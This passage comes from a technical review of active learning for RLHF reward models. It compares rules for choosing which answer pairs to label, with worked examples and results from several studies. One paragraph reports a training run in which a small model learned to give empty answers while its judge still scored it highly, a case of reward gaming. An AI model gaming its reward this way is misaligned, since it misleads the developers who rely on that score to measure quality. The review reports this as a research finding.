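- Pair C gets 0.97 from all five, but most people would prefer the other answer.

Pair B's average is 0.5. The squared distances from it are 0.16, 0.16, 0.09, 0.09 and 0, so the variance is 0.50 / 5 = 0.10. For BALD, the average prediction has an entropy of 1 bit and the five separate predictions have an average entropy of 0.68, which leaves 0.32 bits. The results for all the rules are:

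| Rule | Pair A | Pair B | Pair C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to 50%, in bits | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.19 | A or B |
| Variance across the ensemble | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | B |
| BALD, in bits | 0 | 0.32 | 0 | B |
| Thompson sampling: chance that two draws favour different answers | 50% | 50% | 0% | A or B |
| Fisher information, p̄(1 − p̄) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.03 | A or B |

The Thompson row assumes that each prompt has only these two answers and that a coin toss settles ties. The tie with pair A occurs only because its probability is exactly 0.5. If all five models gave it 0.51, they would all rank the same answer higher, and Thompson sampling would never select the pair for labelling. For the Fisher row, a D-optimal design would use the embeddings of A and B to select the pair that differed more from those already labelled.

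Even with an ensemble, closeness to 50% can't distinguish pair A from pair B, because averaging the models' predictions hides their disagreement. This measure can do worse with a single reward model. If the developer had only the first of the five models, pair B would get a probability of 0.1 and look fairly settled, so the developer would request a label for pair A.

None of these rules picks pair C, although its label would probably teach the model most. As derived above, the correction to the score difference is proportional to y − p. If the annotator picks the second answer in pair C, the correction has a size of 0.97, compared with 0.5 for either label on pair A. But the rules are applied before the label is known, so they rely on the model's own forecast, which gives this outcome a 3% chance. Adding more models would not help if they shared this error.

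A rule that selects the most confident predictions would choose pair C. Shen and colleagues test such a rule, which picks the pairs with the largest difference in scores (3.5 for pair C and 0 for pair A). But if the model's probabilities are well calibrated, only about one in 33 of its 97% predictions is wrong, so most labels would confirm what it already predicts. Uniform sampling ignores the predictions, so it would pick C one time in three here.

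### Filling a batch without duplicates

When labels are delivered weekly, a developer usually has to choose hundreds or thousands of pairs before seeing any of the results. Taking the highest-scoring pairs is then a mistake. If the pool contains 200 similar, high-scoring pairs about maritime insurance claims, all 200 go into the batch, because the scores aren't updated until the labels arrive. Labels for a few of those pairs might have been enough to resolve the model's uncertainty about the subject.

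The value falls, for example, if the batch contains two copies of pair B and two annotators label them independently. The first label is worth 0.32 bits, but the second is worth only 0.20 because the first already gives some evidence about which models are right. A pair on an unrelated subject with the same spread of predictions would still be worth the full 0.32. BatchBALD, an extension of BALD, corrects for this overlap by measuring the information in all the batch's labels together.

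D-optimal design makes a similar correction using the determinant of the information matrix. Suppose each embedding has two numbers and each pair has p = 0.5. If both pairs in a batch differ by 1 in only the first number, their information adds up to 0.5 for that number and 0 for the second, so the determinant is 0.5 × 0 = 0. If one pair differs by 1 in only the first number and the other by 1 in only the second, the determinant is 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625. The total information is the same in both batches, but only the second batch provides information about both numbers.

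Finding the best batch exactly is impractical because there are too many combinations, so Shen and colleagues approximate it. They start with the whole pool, calculate how much the determinant would fall if each pair were given slightly less weight, and keep the pairs with the largest effect. Near-duplicates score low because removing any one of them barely lowers the determinant.

In a small demonstration, each rule selected 200 comparisons per round among points on a plane. The closeness-to-50% rule picked pairs of points with nearly equal rewards. D-optimal design also spread its choices out and often compared many points with the same one, which links their scores. It performed best of the eight rules tested on language-model data.

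Smaller batches reduce the problem, because the model can learn from each one before the developer chooses the next. Retraining is fast when the embedding is fixed. Shen and colleagues retrained a small network on 10,000 labels in only a few minutes, so the delay comes from the annotators.

### Is a wide interval worth a label?

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) argues that D-optimal and G-optimal design are poorly suited to preference learning because they try to measure scores precisely. To rank two answers, a developer needs to know only whether the difference between their scores is above or below zero.

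Suppose one pair's score difference lies between 1 and 5, and another's between −0.3 and 0.7. G-optimal design would request the next label for the first pair, because its interval is four times as wide. But every value in that interval is positive, so the winner is already known. The second interval includes both negative and positive values, so only that pair's winner is still in doubt.

If we require the score difference to be at least two standard errors from zero, using the standard error above, establishing the winner takes about 11 labels when people split 97 to 3 and about 400 when they split 55 to 45. A method that divides its labels evenly between these two pairs will collect far too many for the 97 to 3 pair.

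Zhao and Jun's simpler algorithm scores each pair by

w − |m|,

where m is the estimated score difference and w is the distance from m to either end of its confidence interval. The score is positive only if the interval includes zero. In the example, the first pair gets 2 − 3 = −1 and the second gets 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. The algorithm asks about the pair with the highest score, updates the model and repeats. If one standard deviation of the five models' score differences serves as w, the earlier pairs A, B and C get 0, 1.6 and −3.5. The rule chooses B, and puts the confident error last.

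They prove how many labels this can save in an artificial case with d pairs, where labelling one pair gives no information about the others. Every pair has a score difference of 1 except one, which has a small difference ε. The G-optimal method needs on the order of d/ε² labels, because it keeps asking about every pair until the hardest is settled. The new rule needs about d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels against 200, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. If every pair were equally hard, the advantage would disappear.

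Zhao and Jun's other algorithm has a stronger guarantee. It works in rounds, dropping pairs once their winner is clear and allocating labels among the rest to minimize the largest ratio of uncertainty to score difference. The main term in its label count is close to the minimum for any method, within a factor that depends on how lopsided the preferences are. The proof requires labels whose selection did not depend on earlier answers, so the algorithm ends by collecting a second set of labels for all the pairs from its main rounds. Zhao and Jun skip this step in their experiments.

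Zhao and Jun tested the simpler algorithm on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset, using a fixed embedding from a small Gemma model and batches of 50 labels. Averaged over 50 runs, it predicted held-out preferences more accurately than random choice and four other selection methods. D-optimal design did well early and then stalled, while choosing the comparisons with predicted probabilities closest to 50% started slowly and nearly caught up. Zhao and Jun attribute the stall to D-optimal design ignoring the labels it collects. That can't be the whole explanation, because their formula for D-optimal design includes the weight p(1 − p), which depends on the labels through the model's current predictions.

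They also used the trained reward models to choose the best of eight answers to each of 1,000 new prompts, with two larger reward models as judges. The new rule outperformed all five alternatives at each of three label budgets. Its lead over D-optimal design was among the smaller ones, and some of the confidence intervals included zero.

The new algorithm, which works in rounds, was tested only on synthetic data, with 60 easy pairs and 40 hard ones. The hard pairs all differed in essentially the same way. Selecting pairs by closeness to 50% concentrated labels on the hard pairs, revealed little about the other directions, and did much worse than every other method. This is an extreme case of the near-duplicate problem. The new algorithm settled the most pairs, but the test used 10,000 to 20,000 labels for 100 pairs. It also counted a pair as settled when the estimated score difference exceeded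 its uncertainty, which is almost exactly what the algorithm is designed to achieve.

The case against the classical designs is strongest when the goal is to identify the winner accurately. Razin and colleagues showed that reinforcement learning also uses the size of the score differences, so it may be worth narrowing an interval of 1 to 5 for a difference even though the winner is clear. Zhao and Jun do not establish how their rule affects the final language model.

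Their goal of finding the winner in every pair also puts a high value on near-ties, where it matters least which answer wins. If a pair shares nothing with the rest of the pool, 400 expert labels at about $39 each would cost nearly $16,000, and the developer would learn that 55% of experts prefer one answer to the other.

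## Results when questions are picked from a fixed pool

Researchers can test selection without paying for new labels by using pairs that annotators have already labelled. They hide the labels, reveal only those for the pairs each method selects, and compare the resulting reward models on held-out pairs. Uniform sampling draws on the same pairs as the selective methods, so any difference in the results comes from the selection. In such experiments, the gain in label efficiency has ranged from none to at least eightfold.

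*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* used its ensemble to choose questions about simulated robots and Atari games. Gleave and Irving (2022) report in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* that this saved labels in about three quarters of the tasks, though the benefit varied greatly between tasks. They found no benefit when they tried a similar approach on a language model.

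### A null result on summaries

Gleave and Irving used a dataset in which people had compared machine-written summaries of Reddit posts. The training pool held 92,858 comparisons, and the budget was 4,096 labels. At each step, a selection rule ranked 16 random comparisons, and the researchers revealed the label of the top one. They tried ranking by how close the predicted preference was to 50%, by variance across an ensemble, and by a version of Thompson sampling, each with a 417-million-parameter reward model. Over five runs, none of these rules significantly outperformed random choice. The result was the same with 1,024 labels and on a separate test set of news summaries.

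The experiment could have missed an improvement of a percentage point or two. Even with all 92,858 labels, a model of this size agreed with the annotators on only about 62% of test pairs, with a margin of error of 3 percentage points. Guessing would give 50%, so selection had little room to make a difference.

Gleave and Irving also tested whether the ensemble's disagreement predicted its errors. They needed the true probability that people would prefer each summary, which a single human label can't provide. So they trained a model on the whole dataset, treated its predictions as the truth, and used it to label data for new ensembles. For each pair of summaries, they could then compare the ensemble's disagreement with the error in its average prediction.

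The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 for an ensemble of three and 0.36, the best result, for an ensemble of 42. A correlation of 1 would mean that more disagreement always went with a larger error. At 0.36, if both quantities followed bell curves, the pair with the most disagreement out of 16 would typically have a larger error than about three quarters of the pool, compared with half for a random pair. But a correlation this low also means that the ensemble often agreed on predictions that were badly wrong.

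The likely cause is that the members were too similar. Each started from the same pre-trained language model with a new, random last layer, and training adjusted the whole network. Starting from a pre-trained model saves labels because the reward model can stay close to what the language model has already learned. Gleave and Irving suspect that this closeness also keeps the members from disagreeing where they are wrong. They suggest pre-training several smaller language models separately, or using far larger ensembles. They extrapolate from their results that thousands of members might be enough.

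### Duplicates in the pool

Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, used the same Reddit dataset and found another problem, repeated prompts. The dataset's pairs cover only about 14,000 distinct prompts, so each appears between six and seven times on average. The researchers filled batches of 320 using BALD, which scores each pair by how much information its label should provide. Only about 70% of the prompts in a typical batch were distinct, so much of the budget was spent on repeated prompts.

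BAL-PM adds a bonus to the BALD score for prompts that differ from those already chosen. It counts how many chosen prompts lie close to a candidate in the language model's embedding space, and the bonus shrinks as that number grows. It updates the count after every pick, so once a prompt about maritime insurance enters the batch, similar prompts drop in the ranking.

The reward model was an ensemble of small networks on top of a 7-billion-parameter language model with fixed weights. Training started with 320 labels and added 75 batches of 320, about 24,000 in total. Melo and colleagues evaluated the model by the probability it gave to annotators' choices on held-out pairs. On Reddit summaries, BAL-PM matched random selection with 33% fewer labels, a 1.5-fold gain. On news summaries it needed 68% fewer, a 3.1-fold gain, although all the training labels came from Reddit. BALD alone beat random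 selection only on the news summaries.

The news result may be closer to a developer's situation, because users' prompts will rarely match the ones in the pool. However, it comes from a single test set of 2,284 comparisons.

The researchers repeated the Reddit experiment with language models of 70 billion and 140 billion parameters. BAL-PM still saved 31% to 33% of the labels, and BALD still saved none. Plain uncertainty selection failed on this dataset at every size from 417 million to 140 billion parameters, so the failure is unlikely to be due to small models.

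Variety alone was not enough either, since performance fell when Melo and colleagues removed the uncertainty score and kept only the bonus for new prompts. The ensemble's disagreement was therefore informative, but BALD on its own lost the benefit by selecting near-duplicates. Duplicates probably explain less of Gleave and Irving's result, because 16 random comparisons rarely include the same prompt twice. But similar prompts could still have been selected step after step.

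A developer would find it hard to save as much as BAL-PM did. Melo and colleagues used a separate set of 33,083 labelled comparisons, more than the 24,000 the method selected, to decide when to stop training and to tune the bonus. A smaller set might do, but the developer would still have to pay for it. The method also retrained the reward model after every batch. If a supplier delivered one batch a week, 75 batches would take almost a year and a half. Larger batches would mean fewer rounds, but the uncertainty scores would be out of date for longer.

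### Labels from people and labels from simulators

The largest gain comes from an experiment without human labels. In *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) tested a method called APO. Given a fixed embedding, APO picks the pairs whose score differences have the widest intervals. In the first task, a language model had to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier labelled 5,000 pairs of continuations, always marking the more positive one as preferred.

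A reward model based on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, was more accurate when trained on 5% of the pairs chosen by APO than on 40% chosen at random. APO therefore needed at most an eighth as many labels to reach the same accuracy (250 against 2,000). The researchers then trained language models against both kinds of reward model, using 10% of the labels for APO and 40% for random choice. Judged by the classifier, the APO version won 60% of the time.

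This was an unusually easy setting for selection. The classifier always labels a given pair the same way, so the labels contain no aleatoric uncertainty and none are wasted on pairs like the mortgage one. A positive tone is also much easier to learn than answer quality.

Zhou and Biyik allow a more direct comparison because they tried the same methods on simulated and human labels. Their twelve tasks involve simulated robots that walk, twirl a pen or navigate a maze, and each question asks which of two short recordings is better. The reward models were tiny networks with two hidden layers of 64 units. Each started with 8 labels and then received 60 more from a pool of 150,000 pairs. The simulated annotator chose the recording with the higher true reward in all but roughly 5% to 15% of its answers.

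The researchers used BALD with five ways of estimating uncertainty, and scored each by how quickly its predictions improved:

- For an ensemble of five networks, selection raised the score by 0.12 over random choice.
- It raised the score by 0.04 for a Bayesian approximation of the whole network, and by 0.03 for a Bayesian last layer.
- With dropout, selection made no significant difference.
- For PreferenceEKF, the Kalman filter method that the study proposes, the increase was only 0.01 and could have been due to chance.

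PreferenceEKF still learned faster than the ensemble. With selection, it scored 0.05 higher than the ensemble, so even with random questions it must have scored about 0.04 higher than the ensemble did with selection. Here, a better way of learning from labels raised the score more than a better way of choosing questions. The formula used to choose questions also mattered. When Zhou and Biyik replaced BALD with variance across the models or closeness to 50%, neither PreferenceEKF nor the Bayesian last layer did better than with random questions.

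The ensemble's large gain fits Gleave and Irving's explanation of their own failure, since its networks started from different random weights instead of a shared language model. But when Zhou and Biyik switched to labels from crowd workers, none of the five methods outperformed its random version, and none predicted the labels well. This test had five runs per task instead of twelve, so it was less likely to detect small gains.

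*Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Park and Collins, 2026) found a substantial saving in a simulation of a related problem, in which a robotic device that assists the body learns what its user values. The simulated user tries a new setting and says whether its effects are better than those of the previous one. The algorithm composes each new setting rather than selecting it from a fixed pool. It must also learn how settings affect the user, which a reward model for chatbot answers does not have to do.

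Random questions took 958 comparisons to reduce the error on held-out preferences to 10%. A version of BALD took 563, and the researchers' own rule took 413, about 2.3 times fewer than random questions. Their rule picks the setting that should most reduce the remaining uncertainty about close choices, including choices between settings the user has not tried. At two minutes per comparison, it would save a real user about 18 hours compared with random questions.

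The size of the saving depends on the test. When Park and Collins left out the closest test pairs, their rule needed only about 50 comparisons. BALD's advantage shrank as they increased the number of effects a user might care about, and in the most complex setting it needed more comparisons than random choice.

| Experiment | Reward model | Source of labels | Selection compared with random choice |
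|---|---|---|---|
| Gleave and Irving | Language model, 417 million parameters | People | No significant gain with 4,096 labels |
| Melo and colleagues, BALD alone | Small networks on a 7-billion-parameter language model | People | No gain on Reddit, some gain on news |
| Melo and colleagues, BAL-PM | The same | People | 33% fewer labels on Reddit, 68% fewer on news |
| Das and colleagues, film reviews | GPT-2 | Classifier | At least 87.5% fewer labels |
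| Zhou and Biyik, simulated labels | Tiny networks | Simulator | Three of five methods improved |
| Zhou and Biyik, crowd labels | Tiny networks | People | None of five methods improved |
| Park and Collins | Flexible statistical model | Simulator | 57% fewer labels |

Noise alone doesn't explain why simulated labels give better results. The simulated annotator in the robot tasks made many mistakes, and three methods still improved. Park and Collins found that noise made every method need more comparisons but increased the relative advantage of selection.

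A more likely explanation is that Zhou and Biyik's simulated annotator makes mistakes according to the Bradley-Terry formula, which the reward models also use, so a model can learn which pairs are close and expect errors there. Crowd workers, however, may want different things, and a single score per recording can't represent two groups with opposite tastes. Zhou and Biyik blame this kind of disagreement for the poor results. A developer should therefore be wary of any saving measured only on simulated labels.

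### Are near-ties worth asking about?

In Gleave and Irving's experiment, the reward model's probabilities were fairly well calibrated, yet choosing the pairs with predictions closest to 50% did not help. Their explanation is that annotators' disagreement varied widely from pair to pair and was often large enough to obscure what the model could still learn.

In one test, Melo and colleagues kept the bonus for new prompts but replaced BALD with the total uncertainty of the prediction, which combines the model's own uncertainty with disagreement among annotators. The method did much worse. In datasets like this one, two annotators typically agree only 60% to 75% of the time, so a rule that can't separate the two has many unhelpful pairs to choose from.

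Zhao and Jun argue the opposite, that near-ties are informative because they are the most ambiguous pairs. Their theory assumes that every pair has a true winner, but the mortgage pair has none. Their practical rule would still request some labels for that pair, then shift to other pairs as the interval narrowed.

Shen and colleagues recommend picking questions with moderate differences in score and a wide range of embeddings. The two versions of D-optimal design, which limit the number of similar near-ties in a batch, gave the best and most stable results across two datasets and three language models with 2 billion to 8 billion parameters.

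All of these positions imply that a developer should avoid lopsided pairs, whose labels are easy to predict. They differ on how much to spend on the closest pairs, and the right amount depends on whether the uncertainty is epistemic or aleatoric.

### How the pool affects the result

Selection should help more when the pool contains many unhelpful pairs, because random choice then wastes more of the budget. For their second experiment, Das and colleagues built such a pool from about 17,300 comparisons in Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset. They sorted the comparisons by the difference between the scores that an existing 7-billion-parameter reward model gave the two answers. About 43% were near-ties, with scores that differed by less than 1, and 19% were clear, with scores that differed by more than 3. In the training pool of 8,000, they raised the share of near-ties to 56% and cut the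 share of clear pairs to 12.5%, and they expected random choice to do badly on this mixture.

With Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, APO produced a more accurate reward model than random choice for budgets of up to 4,000 labels. It did so whether the labels arrived in 5 batches or 20, and both methods did better with 20. When each method used 2,000 labels, language models trained against the APO reward model won 60% of comparisons with those trained against the random-choice reward model. The judge was the same 7-billion-parameter model that had sorted the pairs. Selection can therefore help with a difficult pool, but the gain would probably have been smaller with an ordinary sample of the dataset.

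A developer can also enlarge the pool without writing new answers, by comparing answers to different prompts. *Active Reward Modeling* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025), the conference version of *Reviving The Classics*, reports that this significantly improved labelling efficiency. The Bradley-Terry model allows such comparisons because it puts every answer on one scale. With ten answers to each of a thousand prompts, there are 45,000 pairs that share a prompt but almost 50 million pairs in total. However, annotators may find these questions strange. Comparing an explanation of the sky's colour with an explanation of a mortgage is much harder than comparing two explanations of the same thing.

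Random choice can also miss rare prompts, as Das and colleagues prove with an artificial example. In it, a pool contains a million prompts with two answers each, and the difference between the two answers' embeddings has two numbers. That difference is (1, 0) for every prompt except one rare prompt, where it is (−0.5, 0.87). The true weights are proportional to (0.5, 0.87), so the first answer is better by the same amount for every prompt.

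A developer who labels 10,000 of the 1,000,000 prompts at random has a 99% chance of missing the rare one. If that happens, the labels provide information about the first number only, and a model that fits them puts all its weight on that number. It ranks every prompt correctly except the rare one. More labels on ordinary prompts would make the model more confident without correcting the mistake.

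APO would label the rare prompt first or second, because a single label on an ordinary prompt leaves the second number almost completely uncertain. This would barely improve average accuracy, since it affects only one prompt in a million. Das and colleagues instead measure the worst error on any prompt, and random choice fails on that measure. However, APO finds the rare prompt only because its embedding is different. If the language model gave it nearly the same embedding as the ordinary prompts, its interval would be no wider than theirs, and APO would probably miss it too.

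## Results when the model writes new answers to compare

When the language model keeps writing new answers during training, a selection rule has more answers to choose from than in a fixed pool. Random choice also benefits, because its labels go to new answers too. Three studies from 2026 tested selection on newly written answers. One reports a gain of more than tenfold, one found no consistent gain, and one found a sixfold gain from rules that favour comparisons with a fairly predictable winner.

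### A tenfold gain with two causes

Asghari and colleagues started with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that could follow instructions but had not yet gone through RLHF. They collected one label for each of 200,000 training prompts on subjects such as writing, coding and science. A reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human labels simulated the annotator. It scored both answers to a prompt, used the scores to calculate the Bradley-Terry probability that each would win, and picked the winner at random according to those probabilities.

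The selective method handles 64 prompts at a time:

1. The current policy writes 16 answers to each prompt, drawing each word or word fragment from the five likeliest so that the answers differ.
2. The reward model converts each answer into an embedding, and 100 small heads each turn the embedding into a score.
3. The 16 answers form 120 pairs. For each pair, every head gives a probability that the first answer would win, and the method calculates the variance of these 100 probabilities.
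4. The pair with the greatest variance goes to the simulated annotator.
5. The 64 new labels update the reward model and its heads. The reward model's scores then update the policy, which writes the next answers.

Each head is the sum of a network that learns from the labels and a network with fixed random weights. The fixed network helps keep the heads different. Together, the heads add well under 5% to the model's size.

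One task was to classify a remark about getting water from food as positive or negative. The pair of answers with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral." A label on the first pair would be wasted. Random choice can easily pick such a pair, because the same model's answers to a short question are often nearly identical.

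The researchers compared the trained model's answers with the starting model's on 1,000 new prompts and measured the win rate, which is the average probability that the simulator would prefer the trained model's answer. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the selective method matched the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000, a more than tenfold gain in label efficiency.

Offline training, however, differs from the selective method both in labeling random pairs and in taking all its answers from the starting model. A fairer baseline in the same study is online training without selection. As in the selective method, the current policy writes 16 answers and the models update after every 64 labels, but the pair to label is chosen at random from the 16. The two methods also use heads of different shapes, though the researchers found that this change did not improve the other methods.

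The gains from online training and from selection multiply. If online training alone needed 50,000 labels to match the offline result, selection would add a further 2.5-fold gain, but if it needed only 25,000, selection would add just 1.25-fold. Asghari and colleagues plot both online curves but don't quantify the gap between them. According to The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a newsletter review of the study, plain online training and periodic training both help but don't match the selective method. Selection therefore improves on random choice, but the tenfold figure also includes the gain from online training.

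The online methods also depended on a fix to the training. In earlier versions, the win rate rose for a while and then collapsed. Each answer's training signal was the probability that it would beat its partner, minus one half, so likely losers got a negative signal. Adding a small positive constant to every signal prevented the collapse. Without this fix, a developer could lose much of the benefit of online training, even with well-chosen pairs.

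With paid annotators, the schedule would be even harder to keep than BAL-PM's, which has 75 batches. At 64 labels per batch, 20,000 labels require about 312 batches, which would take six years at one batch per week.

### Extrapolating to a thousandfold gain

Asghari and colleagues also project that a million labels chosen by their method would match a billion under offline training. To get this thousandfold gain, they fitted the same kind of curve to each method's win rate:

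w(n) = 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b).

Here n is the number of labels, and a is the value of n at which the curve passes through 50%, where the trained model is no better than the starting model. The exponent b sets how quickly the loss rate, 1 − w, shrinks. Each doubling of n multiplies the loss rate by 2^(−b).

Write a₁ and b₁ for the selective method's curve and a₀ and b₀ for the offline one. Setting the two win rates equal shows that offline training needs a₀(n/a₁)^(b₁/b₀) labels to match n selective ones. Dividing by n gives the gain, which therefore grows in proportion to

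n^(b₁/b₀ − 1).

If both curves had the same exponent, the gain would stay constant. For the gain to rise from 10 at 20,000 labels to 1,000 at a million, b₁ must be about 2.2 times b₀. The projection is sensitive to this ratio. If b₁ were 1.8 times b₀, the gain at a million labels would be about 230.

The experiment had 200,000 training prompts with one label each, so the projection extends to five times as many labels for the selective method and 5,000 times as many for offline training. The formula also assumes that both win rates approach 100% given enough labels. If either levels off below that, the thousandfold figure is no longer meaningful.

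The simulator is another reason for caution, since the gains from selection in Zhou and Biyik's experiments disappeared when crowd workers supplied the labels.

### Uncertain answers and good answers

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study by an overlapping team, isolates the effect of selection better. It kept the language model fixed and trained only the reward model, which had ten heads. Gemini Nano, a small Google model, wrote 100 answers to each prompt, and a selection rule picked two of them for a label. At test time, the reward model picked the best of 100 new answers. The baseline used two random answers from the same model and the same schedule of 32 labels per batch.

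The best rule was double Thompson sampling, which draws two heads at random and pairs the answer each one scores highest. With about 3,000 labels, it matched the win rate that random choice reached with 30,000. This roughly tenfold saving is larger than the two- to fivefold gains that Asghari and colleagues report for earlier work of this kind. The labels again came from a simulator, but they were noisy, with two labels on the same pair agreeing only about 62% of the time.

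Some of this gain could have come from asking about good answers, so Dwaracherla and colleagues tested a rule that favoured high-scoring answers but ignored uncertainty. It was the best of the rules that used a single reward estimate, but it did much worse than Thompson sampling. On one prompt, the simulator preferred the first of two answers 57.5% of the time. Both methods wrongly favoured the second at some point, but only Thompson sampling, whose uncertainty interval still allowed for the first answer being better, later corrected the mistake.

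Choosing the pair with the greatest variance worked very well at first and then fell far behind. The researchers suggest that this rule uses labels to gain information that doesn't help find the best answer, such as a more exact score for an answer already known to be poor. Every method's win rate also appeared to level off, which they attribute to the reward model's limited capacity. This is evidence against a formula in which win rates keep rising towards 100%.

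The greatest-variance rule did much better in the larger 2026 study than in the 2024 study, likely because the policy writing the answers improved after every batch. Even the most uncertain pair therefore consisted of answers that the improved policy might give. In the 2024 study, all the candidates came from an unchanging model, so the pool always contained the same share of poor answers. Neither study tested this explanation.

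### No consistent gain in online DPO

Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, also used on-policy answers, but trained the policy directly with DPO. They used four small models (Gemma-2B, Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B) on tasks covering harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. The labels came from three reward models (DeBERTa, Skywork and the safety-focused Beaver) and three versions of GPT-5 acting as AI judges.

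Their selection rule follows *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) by Muldrew and colleagues, an early proposal for choosing pairs during DPO. The rule first keeps the prompts for which the policy's answers have the highest entropy, then keeps the pairs with the largest difference in DPO's implicit score. Entropy is estimated as the average of −log(probability) over the answers the policy has just written.

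Neither step measures how uncertain a reward model is. Entropy is high whenever the policy spreads its probability over many answers, so a request for a poem may qualify even if the model can reliably rank poems by quality. A large difference in implicit score means the policy already strongly favours one answer. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence about rules based on an ensemble's disagreement.

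The researchers tested 27 combinations of task, model and judge, with three runs of each method. Random choice had the higher average win rate in 17 combinations and the selective rule in 10. Random choice was ahead in all six combinations with GPT-5 judges. The largest of those six gaps was for Qwen3-1.7B on harmlessness, where random choice won 85% of comparisons with the starting model and the selective rule won 66%. When the full GPT-5 judged Qwen2.5-7B, random choice won 55% and the selective rule 49%, so the selective rule did not improve on the starting model.

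Oh and colleagues suggest that on-policy answers already provide such a useful mix of comparisons that selecting among them adds little. They also argue that models with strong pretraining need only light steering. They tested no model above 7 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

Selection sometimes prevented a collapse in general ability, as measured on seven standard benchmarks. In one run that trained Gemma-2B to be harmless, with Beaver as the judge, the average answer shrank from 206 characters to none. By step 500 all 16 of the model's sample answers were empty, yet its win rate by Beaver's scores was still above 70%.

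For Gemma-2B on this task, benchmark accuracy fell by an average of 9.6 percentage points under random choice with Beaver as the judge, and by 12.4 points with DeBERTa. Under the selective rule, it changed by less than half a point with either judge. But the selective rule did not always prevent a drop in accuracy. On general instructions with the Skywork judge, Gemma-2B lost more than 9 points under both methods. On the same task with DeBERTa, Llama-3.2-3B lost an average of 9.4 points under the selective rule and gained 1.1 under random choice.

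Selection was also slow. One cycle of choosing pairs and updating the model took 181 seconds on an Nvidia H200 processor, 20.2 times as long as the 9 seconds for random choice, because selection required writing and scoring more candidates. In Google DeepMind's comparison, however, both online methods wrote 16 answers per prompt, so selection added little computation beyond that of the small heads. Even an extra 172 seconds may matter little when the labels come from expensive experts such as lawyers.

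### Choosing pairs with a clear winner

*ActiveUltraFeedback* tests a different idea, that a model learns most from a pair when one answer is much better than the other. For each prompt, 30 open models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, each write an answer. An ensemble of 20 heads on a ready-made Skywork reward model gives every answer a score and an interval around it. A selection rule picks one pair of answers per prompt, and an AI judge, Qwen 3 235B, labels it. The researchers use the labelled pairs to train a separate 8-billion-parameter model.

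They propose two rules:

- Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) draws a random score for each answer from within its interval and takes the answer with the highest. It then draws new scores and takes the answer with the lowest.
- DeltaUCB picks the pair with the highest plausible probability that one answer beats the other. It uses the top of the first answer's interval and the bottom of the second's.

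Suppose a strong answer's score lies between 1.7 and 2.3, a weak one's between −1.3 and −0.7, and an erratic one's between −0.7 and 1.7. The largest plausible difference between the strong and weak answers is 3.6, which gives the strong one a 97% chance of winning. For either pair that includes the erratic answer, the largest plausible difference is 3.0, which gives the higher-scoring answer a 95% chance. DeltaUCB therefore compares the strong answer with the weak one.

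A rule that selects the most uncertain comparison would choose one of the other two pairs, where one answer's chance of beating the other ranges from 50% to 95%. The strong answer's chance of beating the weak one ranges only from 92% to 97%. Uncertainty still has some influence on DeltaUCB, because a wide interval makes a large difference more plausible. If the erratic answer's score could be as low as −2, DeltaUCB would compare it with the strong answer.

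The next table shows the results for about 60,000 prompts. The second column gives the rise in average score on four benchmarks after DPO, from a starting value of 0.506. The third gives the rise on RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, from 0.290. The last two give the judge's average scores for the preferred and rejected answers, on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Rule | Gain after DPO | Gain for a reward model | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
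|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.046 | 0.278 | 4.52 | 3.56 |
| Greatest uncertainty | 0.016 | 0.297 | 3.67 | 3.16 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.023 | 0.224 | 4.86 | 4.58 |
| DRTS | 0.127 | 0.312 | 4.75 | 1.97 |
| DeltaUCB | 0.120 | 0.339 | 4.71 | 2.11 |
| Large model against small, no labels | 0.137 | 0.100 | 4.55 | 2.92 |

The greatest-uncertainty rule chose small, older models unusually often. Their answers vary a lot in quality, which makes their scores hard to predict, while the best models score well almost every time. As a result, even the preferred answers were mediocre. Double Thompson sampling found excellent answers but compared them with others that were nearly as good.

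With the two new rules, 5,000 to 10,000 labels produced better DPO models than 60,000 labels on random pairs, which cuts the number of labels by a factor of at least six. Reward models needed about 40,000 labels to match the full dataset without selection, a factor of only about 1.5. Even that may be optimistic, because when the researchers repeated the two rules with five random seeds, the average gains on RewardBench 2 were 0.277 and 0.282, about the same as the 0.278 for random choice. The repeat may have used different settings, but the advantage for reward models looks much less secure than the advantage for DPO.

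The size of the advantage also depends on the training method. With all the labels, DRTS beat random choice by 0.081 under DPO, and by 0.035 and 0.015 under two alternatives, IPO and SimPO. The SimPO difference is no larger than the typical variation between SimPO runs, although random choice needed many more labels than DRTS to reach a similar score.

The method in the last row of the table always compares the answers of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 0.6-billion-parameter one, and assumes that the larger model's answer is better. It used no labels, yet produced the best DPO result. Much of the benefit of a large quality gap may therefore come from the answers themselves, and a developer may be paying for judgements that it could have guessed. However, the method did badly for reward models, and did worse than DRTS with both alternatives to DPO.

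A large gap is also possible only if the pool contains bad answers. When the researchers limited DRTS to the 15 largest models, its gain after DPO fell from 0.112 to 0.017. With the five largest and five smallest models, the gain was 0.090. This may help explain the null result in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. The second step of the rule tested there also selects for a large gap, but all its candidates come from a single policy, whose answers probably differ much less in quality.

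### When the most uncertain pair is the wrong choice

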